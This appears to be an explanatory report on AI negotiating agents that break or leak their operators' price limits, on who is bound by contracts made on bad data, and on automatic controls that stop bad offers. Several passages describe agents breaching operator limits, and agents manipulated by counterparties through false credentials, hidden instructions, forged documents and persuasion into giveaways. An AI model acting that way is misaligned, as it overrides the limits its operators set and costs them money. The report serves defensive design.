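| GPT-5.1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.4% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.3% | 3.9% | 45.3% | 0.0% |

Reasoning reduced violations wherever they occurred. A small model without reasoning remained unreliable, and its violation rate in one market poorly predicted its rate in the other. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, violated its operator's limit in 35.9% of negotiations in the first market and 16.4% in the second.

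Training can also fix the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B by rewarding profit and penalising any price below cost. Its violation rate fell from about 25% to 0.5% in the first 12 of 72 training steps, and was zero in both test markets. The experiment did not test whether buyers keep to their budgets, because software discarded any bid that exceeded them.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are among the newest models in these experiments, and developers have since released stronger ones. There don't seem to be comparable violation rates yet for models from late 2026. Newer models probably obey an explicit numerical limit at least as well, given the trend across generations, but that is an extrapolation.

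### Revealing the budget

A model can obey a limit only if the limit is in its input, and it writes its messages from that same input, so it could reveal the limit to the other side. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, therefore gives buyers one rule against accepting a price above the reservation price and another against revealing that price in a message. In an item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take.

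Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then moved its price towards the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. Every model except the two DeepSeek models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 sometimes overpaid in this way. If a product retails for $1,000 and the buyer has a budget of $1,200, a purchase at $1,100 wastes at least $100 but stays within the limit, so a check against the budget alone would not catch it.

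An agent can also reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers. Suppose the freight broker's agent offers a carrier $680, then $740, $770 and $785. Each increase is half the previous one, so a carrier who continues the pattern arrives at $800, the agent's limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes the same weakness in an agent that bargains over an insurance premium and raises its offers by smaller amounts as it approaches a budget of $3,000. Encrypting the budget doesn't help, because the insurer still sees the offers. The paper proposes adding random variation to the agent's concessions, which made the counterparty's inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, while 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. For a broker who hires the same carriers every week, one leaked limit could raise the price of many loads.

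### Eagerness to agree

The stronger models more often settle as soon as a price is acceptable than break a limit. In Liu and colleagues' first market, GPT-5.1 with reasoning never sold below cost, but on the deals it closed, it captured only 18% of the difference between cost and list price, compared with 70% for the specially trained model. It contacted nearly all the buyers, yet sold to the one with the highest budget only 38% of the time, barely more often than if it had picked at random. In the five-buyer market, its share of the difference between cost and list price rose to 42%, compared with 77% for the trained model, which had practised against similar buyers and closed fewer deals.

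In one example, the Qwen model was selling a stroller caddy that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Before training, the model contacted only one buyer and accepted $19.00, a profit of 25 cents. One of the buyers it didn't contact could have paid up to $40.11. After training, the model contacted all three buyers, kept asking for the list price, and eventually sold the caddy for $32.50.

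In the first sale, the agent kept to its written limit, but the limit was too low because a seller with one item has to consider what the other buyers would pay. The agent could have learned that only by asking them. A freight broker's agent has the same problem with carriers.

Microsoft's simulated *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where customers' agents shop among businesses' agents, provides similar evidence. Models often took the first offer, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

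The reason models settle so easily is less clear. Liu and colleagues blame training on human ratings, which tends to reward politeness and cooperation. Liang and Xu doubt that such training explains how their agents split the profit, because some models favored the buyer and others the seller. When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

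Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with the largest budgets got discounts up to nearly nine percentage points smaller. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't complete a purchase without a discount.

An operator's instructions can also make a model eager to reach a deal. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) gives a language-model freight broker a target rate, a ceiling and ten rounds, and warns it that without an agreement "you lose this load entirely". The prompt doesn't include the cost of losing the load, so the model can't work out how much it is worth paying to avoid that.

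Some models make the opposite mistake and keep bargaining when no deal is possible. Zhu and colleagues found that weak models acting as buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget, kept asking for lower prices after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This wastes computing time, and in a freight market the broker could also lose the truck.

### Losing track over a long exchange

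As a negotiation goes on, the agent has more figures that it could confuse with its limit. The used-car agent has to distinguish between an asking price of $15,000, a minimum of $12,000, a threshold of $11,500 below which it should end the conversation, and every price the buyer mentions. BMW Toronto's chatbot may have confused figures in this way when it offered a customer the balance of his car loan.

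There is little direct evidence that longer negotiations cause violations. Liang and Xu suggest that every round adds another chance of error, but the flagship models they tested negotiated longest and accepted no losing contracts against copies of themselves. Longer negotiations may therefore increase violations only in models that are already unreliable. They propose measuring error rates by round number but haven't yet done so.

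Researchers often design their experiments so that the agent has little to remember. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), every request to the model repeats its role, its private value, the current offer and the whole conversation. Before each message from the carrier, the freight broker's prompt includes a reminder of how many rounds remain. An agent that has only its opening instructions and a growing email thread may not be as reliable.

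In a spot market, the limit can also change during the conversation. If the broker's agent starts with a ceiling of $800 and the shipper then cuts the rate it will pay, the ceiling drops, and the text the model reads contains both the old ceiling and the new one. None of these experiments reports how often a model applies the old one.

### Believing what the other side says

A language model takes in the carrier's emails as well as its operator's instructions, so a false statement in an email can lead it to act on wrong information about the market, the load or even its own authority. The carrier chooses this error in the model's input and can try again if it fails. A carrier also risks less by lying than by refusing good offers, because it loses nothing if the agent ignores an invented competing bid.

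Some false statements are a normal part of bargaining. In a transcript from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a seller whose cost is $23.24 claims it can't go below $30. The buyer records $30 as the seller's minimum in its private notes, but offers $25 anyway to test the claim. This is sensible because the buyer can't verify the claim, and accepting it as fact would have ruled out a lower price.

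Other statements concern things the operator could check, such as a fee, a company policy or a manager's approval. A model without access to the records can judge only whether the message sounds plausible. *Magentic Marketplace* tested models against dishonest sellers who used false credentials, invented endorsements and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all, but the strongest attacks diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest sellers. Both models date from before mid-2025, so the result is better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current ones would perform.

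An operator can also block most such statements by allowing the agents to exchange only numbers. When Liang and Xu tested this restriction for other reasons, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the captured surplus from 95.4% to 92.8%. These drops are modest, but their contracts contained only a quantity and a payment, whereas a trucker may also need to explain that the trailer is too short or that the driver can't arrive before noon.

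### Shops run by language models

In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. In *Project Vend*, the company reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and that employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days. Results improved in a second phase with newer models, better cost records and a requirement to research prices before quoting them. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the newer models contributed.

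The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to restore discipline but gave in after a reporter supplied forged company documents. Both agents worked from the same conversation, so the second was exposed to the same false information as the first.

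The owner of a British online shop claims that a customer talked its chatbot into giving 80% off an order of about £8,000. If that was the price before the discount, the shop stood to lose about £6,400 in revenue. The claim is unverified, and the owner's account alone can't establish what instructions the chatbot had.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings with one another without human intervention. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The experiment shows that such agents can complete real trades, but they face less pressure when bargaining over colleagues' belongings than when bargaining with a business that expects to profit from their mistakes.

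### How far the results carry over to spot markets

The shop results probably overstate how often customers would try to trick an agent. Employees and reporters had plenty of time, enjoyed the challenge and risked nothing, while a carrier that lies to a broker may lose future work. But a carrier that finds a reliable trick can use it on every load. The shops' agents also had wide discretion over prices and gifts, which a freight agent with a fixed price ceiling doesn't need.

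The laboratory rates may be too high for deployed systems, because Liang and Xu deliberately left out the cost databases, approval steps and fixed rules that companies put around a negotiator. A limit enforced outside the model would block an $850 bid when the ceiling is $800, however persuasive the carrier was, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from revealing the ceiling or accepting a first offer of $795.

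The experiments also simplify the alternative to a deal. Liang and Xu set its value at zero. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to a spot market by telling each agent that it can always trade elsewhere at its reservation price if the negotiation fails. A freight broker's alternative changes by the hour and may disappear. Electricity auctions also differ from the experiments because bidders submit prices and volumes without conversation, so a rival couldn't talk a language model into a worse price, though the model could still misread a forecast.

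All these tests also give the agent a correct limit and measure whether it obeys. The agent that booked a truck on a mistyped rate would have passed them, because it kept to the limit it had.

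## Is the operator bound by a contract its agent made on bad data?

Suppose the freight broker discovers the mistyped rate an hour after its agent has booked the truck for $790. The carrier has already sent a driver, and the broker wants to cancel. The broker will usually have to pay, because the law treats the agent's acceptance as the broker's own, and the carrier had no way of knowing that the shipper would pay only $700. The broker has a better chance of cancelling if the price was so strange that the carrier must have noticed.

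### Whose act is it?

Lawyers use the term "attribution" for the link between a program's output and a person. The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An agent can also contract with a person who knows, or has reason to know, that their own action will complete the deal.

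The Act's special rule for errors protects people who deal with someone else's software. A customer who mistakenly orders ten kettles instead of one, on a website that gave no chance to correct the entry, can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused. The shop has no such right when its own agent makes the error, so it has to rely on ordinary contract law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. The text and guide published by UNCITRAL (2025) describe automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Article 7 attributes a system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An operator can't escape attribution merely because the outcome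 was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty can't rely on what the agent did if both of these conditions hold:

- the operator could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the operator did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It is an exception to the principle, stated in the guide, that a business bears the risk of its own system's output.

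The Article 8 exception is least helpful when the error is small. For the $1,000 trip, it would probably release the broker from the faulty $210 quote, where the truck price was missing, because any shipper would have suspected an error. It would probably not release the broker from the $892.50 quote, where only the fuel surcharge was missing.

A model law is not binding until a legislature enacts it. The United Nations General Assembly recommended this one to all countries in December 2024. The Cambridge International Law Journal reports that the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, but it also has to be enacted. An operator has to check whether its own country has enacted either one, and whether article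 8 was included.

### The trades on Quoine's exchange

In April 2017, two customers of a Singapore crypto exchange paid about 250 times the market price for ether because the exchange's pricing program had lost its data. No one saw the trades until the next morning. The Singapore Court of Appeal decided who had to bear the loss in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran the exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it. Its Quoter Program copied its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

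Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty order book that two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose agent normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders, compared with a market rate of about 0.04. B2C2's agent had in effect failed closed, since the deep price was safe for B2C2. Quoine's software failed open, because it did not check whether its customers could pay and sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

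In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website allowed Quoine to cancel trades based on an "aberrant value", but Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that it changed their contract. The judges held that the risk statement was not part of the contract. The majority added that it would not have applied anyway, because it covered prices that the system had miscalculated, and both programs had worked as designed.

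### Why the defence of mistake failed

Quoine mainly argued that its customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. It is voidable, meaning a court may set it aside, if the other party did not know but should have, and also behaved unconscionably.

Courts can release a seller from a contract at a mistaken price if the buyer knew, or must have realised, that the price was wrong. In 2003, the Singapore online shop Digilandmall listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and its website automatically accepted orders for more than 1,600. The shop did not have to deliver, because the courts found that the buyers knew the price was wrong. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of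 per piece. The judge released the seller because the buyer must have realised the mistake.

In Quoine's case, the court rejected the defence four to one, though all five judges agreed there was no mistake about a term. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the price was exactly what the two programs had produced. The majority compared this with an English case from 2008, in which Statoil settled a claim over a ship's late unloading. Its employee thought unloading had finished on 13 October, but it had finished on 24 October. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, yet the settlement stood, because the date was a reason for the agreed amount and not a term of the contract.

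The same distinction could defeat many claims about pricing agents. If a fault turns an offer of $790 into $7,900, the offer misstates the price. But when the agent reads a blank surcharge as zero and quotes $892.50, it states the price it calculated, and only the reason for that price is wrong. A court that followed the Statoil case strictly would hold the broker to the quote even if the shipper had guessed that the surcharge was missing. Article 8 of the Model Law gives operators more protection because it applies to any action the operator could not have expected.

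The majority added that a mistake about a term would have helped Quoine only if B2C2 had known about it, and nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they took place. Quoine asked the judges to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange and agreeing on the price in person. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not reserved any right to review the result.

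The majority looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and its prices followed from his decisions. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the deep price, and whether he meant to profit from that. They also considered anything he learned before the trades, so a firm that discovers a fault and leaves its program running to exploit it can't rely on not having known about the fault earlier.

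Boonen knew nothing about the password error. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the deep price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority therefore held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. It left the amount of damages to a later hearing.

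Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine set the trades aside. He thought the court could intervene even without a mistake about a term, because the error was so fundamental. His test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's own email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", showed what such a trader would think. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them should not have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

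The majority's test is very hard to meet, because a programmer would have to expect, years in advance, that any trade at a certain price could only result from a mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars who criticised the trial decision, compared this to asking for the foresight of Nostradamus. Mance's test gives a fairer result at 250 times the market price, but it would be harder to apply at 1.2 times, where traders could reasonably disagree about whether there was a mistake.

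### When the agent is a language model

The majority in *Quoine* could look to the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's software did only what Boonen had told it to do. But the developer of a language model, the company that builds a negotiating agent on it and the operator that writes the agent's instructions can't predict what it will say to a particular carrier. The trial judge expected the law to change for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

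Suppose a transmission fault turns the broker's $790 offer into $7,900, and a language model accepts it for the carrier. Nobody at the carrier reads the message until the truck has arrived. On the majority's reasoning, the broker would probably be bound unless the carrier had instructed its agent to accept obvious errors, or had noticed this one in time. Mance would release the broker, because any carrier would recognise the error. Article 8 would probably release the broker too.

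The carrier's agent may even have written in its reasoning that $7,900 looked like a typing error. If software has no mind of its own, as UNCITRAL assumes, that note does not count as the carrier's knowledge, but it would still be good evidence of what the carrier should have known.

An operator whose own model agrees to an absurd price has a different problem under article 8, which requires that the operator could not reasonably have expected the action. Researchers have published how often models break their limits, so a counterparty could argue that an occasional bad deal was foreseeable. The operator could reply that nobody expected this particular deal. The guide partly supports that reply, because the test it gives is what the operator could have expected of the particular action at the time.

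UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when software acts for them. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person deployed it. UNCITRAL decided to leave the question to judges, and no appeal court seems to have answered it yet for a language model. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality in a July 2025 discussion paper, but made no proposals. Legal personality would not help a counterparty much unless the system had money to pay its debts.

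Other lawyers want businesses to settle the matter in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft, which is dated May 2026.

### What a chatbot tells a customer

An operator can also owe money for what its agent says, even when the contract is sound. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

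In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, in the tribunal's summary, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

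Moffatt's case concerned negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who relies on it. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot's offer forms a contract, and Moffatt had paid the price he agreed to. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. BMW Toronto's chatbot did make an offer, but the dealer honoured it after press enquiries, so no court ruled on it.

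The law of misrepresentation can also help an operator if a counterparty deceived its agent. If a carrier invents a competing bid and the broker's agent raises its price in response, the broker may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. The broker would have to prove that the bid was false and influenced the price, which is easier if it has kept the agent's records.

### Exchanges that cancel trades by formula

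Under contract law, the answer depends on what the parties knew, but some exchanges consider only how far the price was from the market. Under Rule 7.10 of the New York Stock Exchange, a trader normally has 30 minutes to request a review of a "clearly erroneous" trade. The exchange compares the trade's price with the last price before it and can cancel the trade if the difference reaches a set percentage.

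| Price before the trade | Difference needed in normal hours | Difference needed in early or late trading |
|---|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| More than $50 | 3% | 6% |

If a $40 share trades at $35 in the evening, the exchange can cancel the trade because the difference is 12.5%, but a trade at $37 stands because the difference is only 7.5%. For most shares, price bands now block such trades in advance during normal hours, so the percentages matter mainly in the early morning and evening.

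The trades on Quoine's exchange would have exceeded all of these percentages. But they took place around midnight, and Boonen's email arrived about six hours later, so a trader's request would have missed a 30-minute deadline. A market that runs all night needs software to flag such trades, or a longer deadline.

The formula also needs a reliable recent price. A widely traded share has one from seconds earlier, but a rural trucking lane may not have had a comparable booking for weeks. Freight brokers and carriers usually contract directly with each other, so they would have to write a cancellation clause themselves. The *Quoine* judgment suggests that such a clause must be in the contract from the start or be added later with proper notice, and must describe the errors it covers. Quoine's clause covered miscalculated prices but needed to cover extreme ones. UNCITRAL's guide says that article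 8 is meant to leave a trading platform's cancellation rules in force.

### Should obvious errors stand?

The case for correcting errors is that an obviously wrong price is useful to almost nobody. It doesn't reflect supply or demand, and it gives one party an unexpected and unearned windfall. Mance also pointed out that such errors can happen without carelessness. A mouse might eat through the cable that supplies the prices, and he saw no reason why the other trader should then keep perhaps millions of dollars.

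The argument for treating trades as final is that others may already have acted on them. B2C2's software had resold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. To return all of it, B2C2 would have had to buy back about 1,000 bitcoin at the price at that time. Mance thought a court could refuse to cancel a trade if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party, but in an active market the court might have to trace thousands of resales to find out whether it would.

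Treating trades as final also gives operators a reason to check their data and maintain safeguards. Quoine could have prevented the loss by updating one program or leaving its alert switched on, and B2C2 had no control over either.

Both arguments depend on timing. Cancelling a trade usually harms few people after ten minutes but can upset many later contracts after a week. By the time of the *Quoine* trial, bitcoin had risen so much that handing over the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, so the judge refused to order it. A short deadline and a published threshold, as on the New York Stock Exchange, therefore seem better than leaving the matter to a court years later. In the Finnish electricity auction of 2023, the exchanges had no agreed procedure for removing a wrong order, so the false price stood.

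### What the software vendor pays

An operator bound by a bad contract may try to recover the loss from the company that sold it the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, so the result depends largely on the contract with the vendor. In its Mondaq article, Foley & Lardner reports that these contracts typically limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, often a year's subscription. They also tend to exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost production or the cost of express freight. The firm advises companies on such contracts and gives no figures on how common these terms are.

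Suppose the broker pays $30,000 a year for its agent, and a fault causes $69,300 in losses within six hours, as in the earlier example where bookings doubled every hour. Even if the vendor is entirely to blame, the broker recovers at most $30,000 and bears the other $39,300. If the contract treats losses on bookings as consequential, the broker may recover nothing.

The broker also has to prove that the vendor caused the loss. The fault may lie in the model, the data feed, the broker's setup, or a lack of supervision, and a different company may be responsible for each. Foley & Lardner recommends negotiating higher liability limits, stating in the contract who must check the data, and requiring the vendor to keep accessible records of the agent's decisions. A small broker that buys a standard subscription will probably have little power to change the terms.

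## Which automatic limits can stop a bad offer before it binds?

If an operator can't cancel a bad contract or recover the loss from its software vendor, it has to stop the offer before it goes out. Automatic controls can reject bad data before the agent uses it, block a single offer, cap the total of all offers, or shut the agent down.

Some of the most detailed public guidance comes from the electricity market. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), which the exchange prepared with 19 energy companies and a traders' association, has a new section on erroneous orders, meaning offers or bids with a price or volume that the sender did not intend. It contains no figures on how many errors each control has stopped, so the case for these controls rests mostly on reasoning about which errors they could detect.

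### Checks on the data

Range checks reject numbers outside plausible bounds, and completeness checks reject records with blanks. An agent can also reject data that are too old or in the wrong unit, and compare a number with a second source. The table shows how such checks apply to the errors in the freight broker's cost estimate.

| Error in the data | Check that catches it | When the check misses it |
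|---|---|---|
| 400 miles read as 400 kilometres | Compare the distance with a map service | Both distances come from the same faulty record |
| Truck price out of date | Reject prices more than a day old | The feed puts a new time stamp on an old price |
| Blank fuel surcharge | Reject incomplete records | Another program has already changed the blank to zero |
| Surcharge of −$150 | Reject negative charges | The field also holds discounts, which can be negative |
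| Surcharge counted twice | Look for duplicate records | The two records have different reference numbers |
| $600 truck price from another lane | Compare with recent prices on the right lane | The lane has had no recent bookings |

A range check on the distance would miss the unit error, because 400 kilometres is about 249 miles, a normal trip for a truck. Range checks work better on very large errors, such as the one in the forecast behind Kinect's bid.

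A second price source helps only if it is independent, because two websites that copy the same feed will show the same wrong price. When two sources disagree, the agent should stop rather than blend them. The crypto lender Nostra's feed blended in a manipulated price.

The broker also has to decide how large a difference between the two sources to accept, since even accurate sources rarely match exactly. If it accepts differences of up to 10%, an estimate of $910 for a trip that costs $1,000 still passes. With the 5% markup, the quote is $955.50 and the broker loses $44.50. A 4% tolerance would block every estimate low enough to cause a loss, provided the second source is accurate, but ordinary differences between the sources would stop the agent more often.

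Live measurements can also serve as a second source. Nord Pool describes a power company whose plants are producing 102 MW less than planned. An alert set at 100 MW would warn its traders not to sell power they can't deliver, but a shortfall of 98 MW would not trigger it.

None of these checks would catch an agent that misinterprets correct data, as BMW Toronto's chatbot may have done with a customer's loan balance. The operator has to check the offer itself to catch that error.

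### Limits on a single offer

A pre-trade limit checks price, volume or total exposure before an offer leaves the operator's system. In one of Nord Pool's examples, a trader means to offer the output of a 20 MW power plant but types 200 MW. If the company has set the limit at the plant's installed capacity, the software flags the offer, and the trader can correct it before gate closure. The limit works because the plant's capacity doesn't depend on what the trader typed.

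The company needs a separate limit for each plant. If it owned ten such plants and had a single limit of 200 MW per bid, the mistaken bid would pass. A limit set at full capacity also misses smaller errors. If half the plant is shut for repairs, the software will still accept a 20 MW bid, although the plant can supply only 10 MW. A minimum volume catches the opposite error of offering too little, which can happen when a system fault sends only some of the company's bids to the exchange.

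To check the price, a seller needs a floor and a buyer needs a ceiling. Neither works if it comes from the data it is supposed to check. Suppose the broker's software never lets a quote fall below the estimated cost of the trip. The quote is 5% above that same estimate, so:

quote − floor = 0.05 × estimated cost

The difference is positive for any positive estimate, so this floor never blocks an offer. The table compares it with a $950 floor taken from the broker's recent invoices for the same lane.

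| Input | Quote | Floor from the same estimate | Floor of $950 from invoices | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | $1,050 | $1,000, passes | Passes | $1,000 |
| Missing fuel surcharge | $892.50 | $850, passes | Blocks | $1,000 |
| Missing truck price | $210 | $200, passes | Blocks | $1,000 |
| Stale truck price | $1,050 | $1,000, passes | Passes | $1,100 |

The independent floor blocks both quotes with missing data. It lets the stale quote through because the invoices date from before truck prices rose.

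A buyer has to choose the independent figure with equal care. The clerk mistyped the shipper's $700 rate as $1,000, so the agent's rule set a ceiling of $800 instead of $500. Comparing the booking with market prices for trucks would not have exposed the error, because $790 was a normal price for the trip. The broker needed a second record of what the shipper had agreed to pay.

A reasonability check like Nord Pool's, which compares bids with earlier ones, doesn't require data on costs or capacity, but it misses errors that were already in the earlier bids. It also flags legitimate changes, such as a plant's first bid after months of repairs. Nord Pool runs its check only on a best-effort basis. Its *Erroneous orders* (2025) warns that if staff can't reach the company that sent an abnormal order, the auction may run with that order in it. A bidder therefore can't rely on the exchange to stop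 its mistakes.

Whether a limit stops an offer also depends on who can override it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader when an order approaches a limit, but the trader can override it. A trader can't override a hard block, and shouldn't be able to get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones.

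ESMA reviewed these controls after a flash crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but that no hard block rejected the whole order. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

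### Limits on the total

Suppose an operator blocks every contract that would lose more than $1,000. A fault then produces 1,000 contracts that each lose $500. Every contract passes the check, and the operator loses $500,000.

A cap on total losses would stop the bad contracts sooner, but only if the software records the losses. An agent with a corrupted cost estimate records a profit on each bad contract, so the operator also needs to cap something the error doesn't affect, such as the number of contracts. With a cap of 50 contracts a day, the same fault would cost at most $25,000 a day.

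A cap on the number of contracts per hour works well when a low price attracts a rush of bookings. In the earlier example, the broker's bookings started at 20 an hour and doubled every hour, and the broker lost $69,300 in six hours. If the agent had paused for a check after making 30 contracts in one hour, it would have stopped during the second hour with 50 contracts and a loss of $2,750.

The same cap would never catch the stale truck price that cost the broker $50,000 over a week, because bookings stayed at their usual 20 an hour. To catch slow errors like this, the broker has to compare its estimates with what it actually pays for trucks. It could stop the agent once confirmed losses reach $1,000, which is 20 contracts that each lose $50. By then the agent will have made more contracts for which the broker hasn't yet hired a truck, so the final loss will be higher.

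A cap also has to cover all the operator's agents together, since ten agents capped at 50 contracts each can make 500 between them. A cap on the number of contracts can't stop a single very large order, such as Kinect's, which only a volume limit can prevent.

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, found that no automatic control enforced it.

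Companies can set a lower cap for a new agent. Nord Pool suggests a "100-10 rule", under which an algorithm may use only 10% of its intended trading limits during its first 100 hours. If the broker wants its agent to make up to 200 contracts a day, the agent would start with a limit of 20. If it lost $55 on every contract, it would lose $1,100 on its first day instead of $11,000. The rule does not protect against data that become corrupted six months later.

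### Stopping the agent

Nord Pool recommends a kill function, which immediately takes an algorithm out of the market. Companies can add a suspend function, which stops new orders but leaves existing ones open. Suspending disturbs the market less, but it is not enough when an agent has already sent quotes based on bad data, because customers can still accept them.

The kill function has to work even when the company's internet connection is down. The company should decide in advance who may use it, because the agent keeps trading while staff discuss whether to stop it. Moonwell's five-day delay in correcting a known price error shows how costly a slow procedure can be. The company also needs to decide who may restart the agent and how that person will confirm that the fault has been fixed.

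A kill function helps only once someone notices a problem, so Nord Pool suggests that companies consider a dead-man's switch. The switch regularly asks the person in charge to confirm they are present and stops the algorithm if they don't answer. This protects against an algorithm running unwatched, but it doesn't help if the supervisor confirms every message without looking at the prices.

An agent that fails closed stops or falls back to a preset offer without waiting for a person. In electricity auctions, this fallback can be a safety bid, an approximate bid that a company enters well before gate closure and updates later. Suppose a wind farm expects to produce 40 MW the next day and enters a bid for 38 MW at nine in the morning. If its forecast feed fails at 11:30, the earlier bid stands. Without that bid, the company would sell nothing in the auction and have to find buyers afterwards.

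Safety bids protect against missing updates but not against wrong ones. A corrupted update that arrives on time and in the right format replaces the safety bid. The morning bid may also be wrong if it uses the same faulty forecast.

In freight, the right response depends on what the broker has already promised. A broker that has not yet quoted the shipper a price can decline the request and lose only the chance of a profit. Once it has promised a truck, stopping the search could cost it $100 for a missed pickup, so the agent should pass the load to an employee or fall back on a preset maximum price that accounts for that cost.

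### Why the limit belongs outside the language model

A price limit in a language model's instructions may not hold. Even a model that rarely breaks its limit can fail eventually, because a carrier can keep trying new arguments until one works.

A separate program can enforce the limit instead:

1. The model proposes an offer in a fixed format, such as the carrier's name, the load and a price of $850.
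2. The separate program looks up the ceiling of $800 in a record that the model can read but not change, or can't see at all.
3. It rejects the offer because $850 is more than $800. Only this program has the password to the booking system, so the model can't make the booking itself.

The separate program never reads the carrier's arguments, so they can't affect the result. ESMA recommends a similar separation for human traders. It wants firms to write hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible, and to involve risk and compliance staff whenever anyone changes them. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must also run its own controls, separate from the clients', and only the broker may change the settings.

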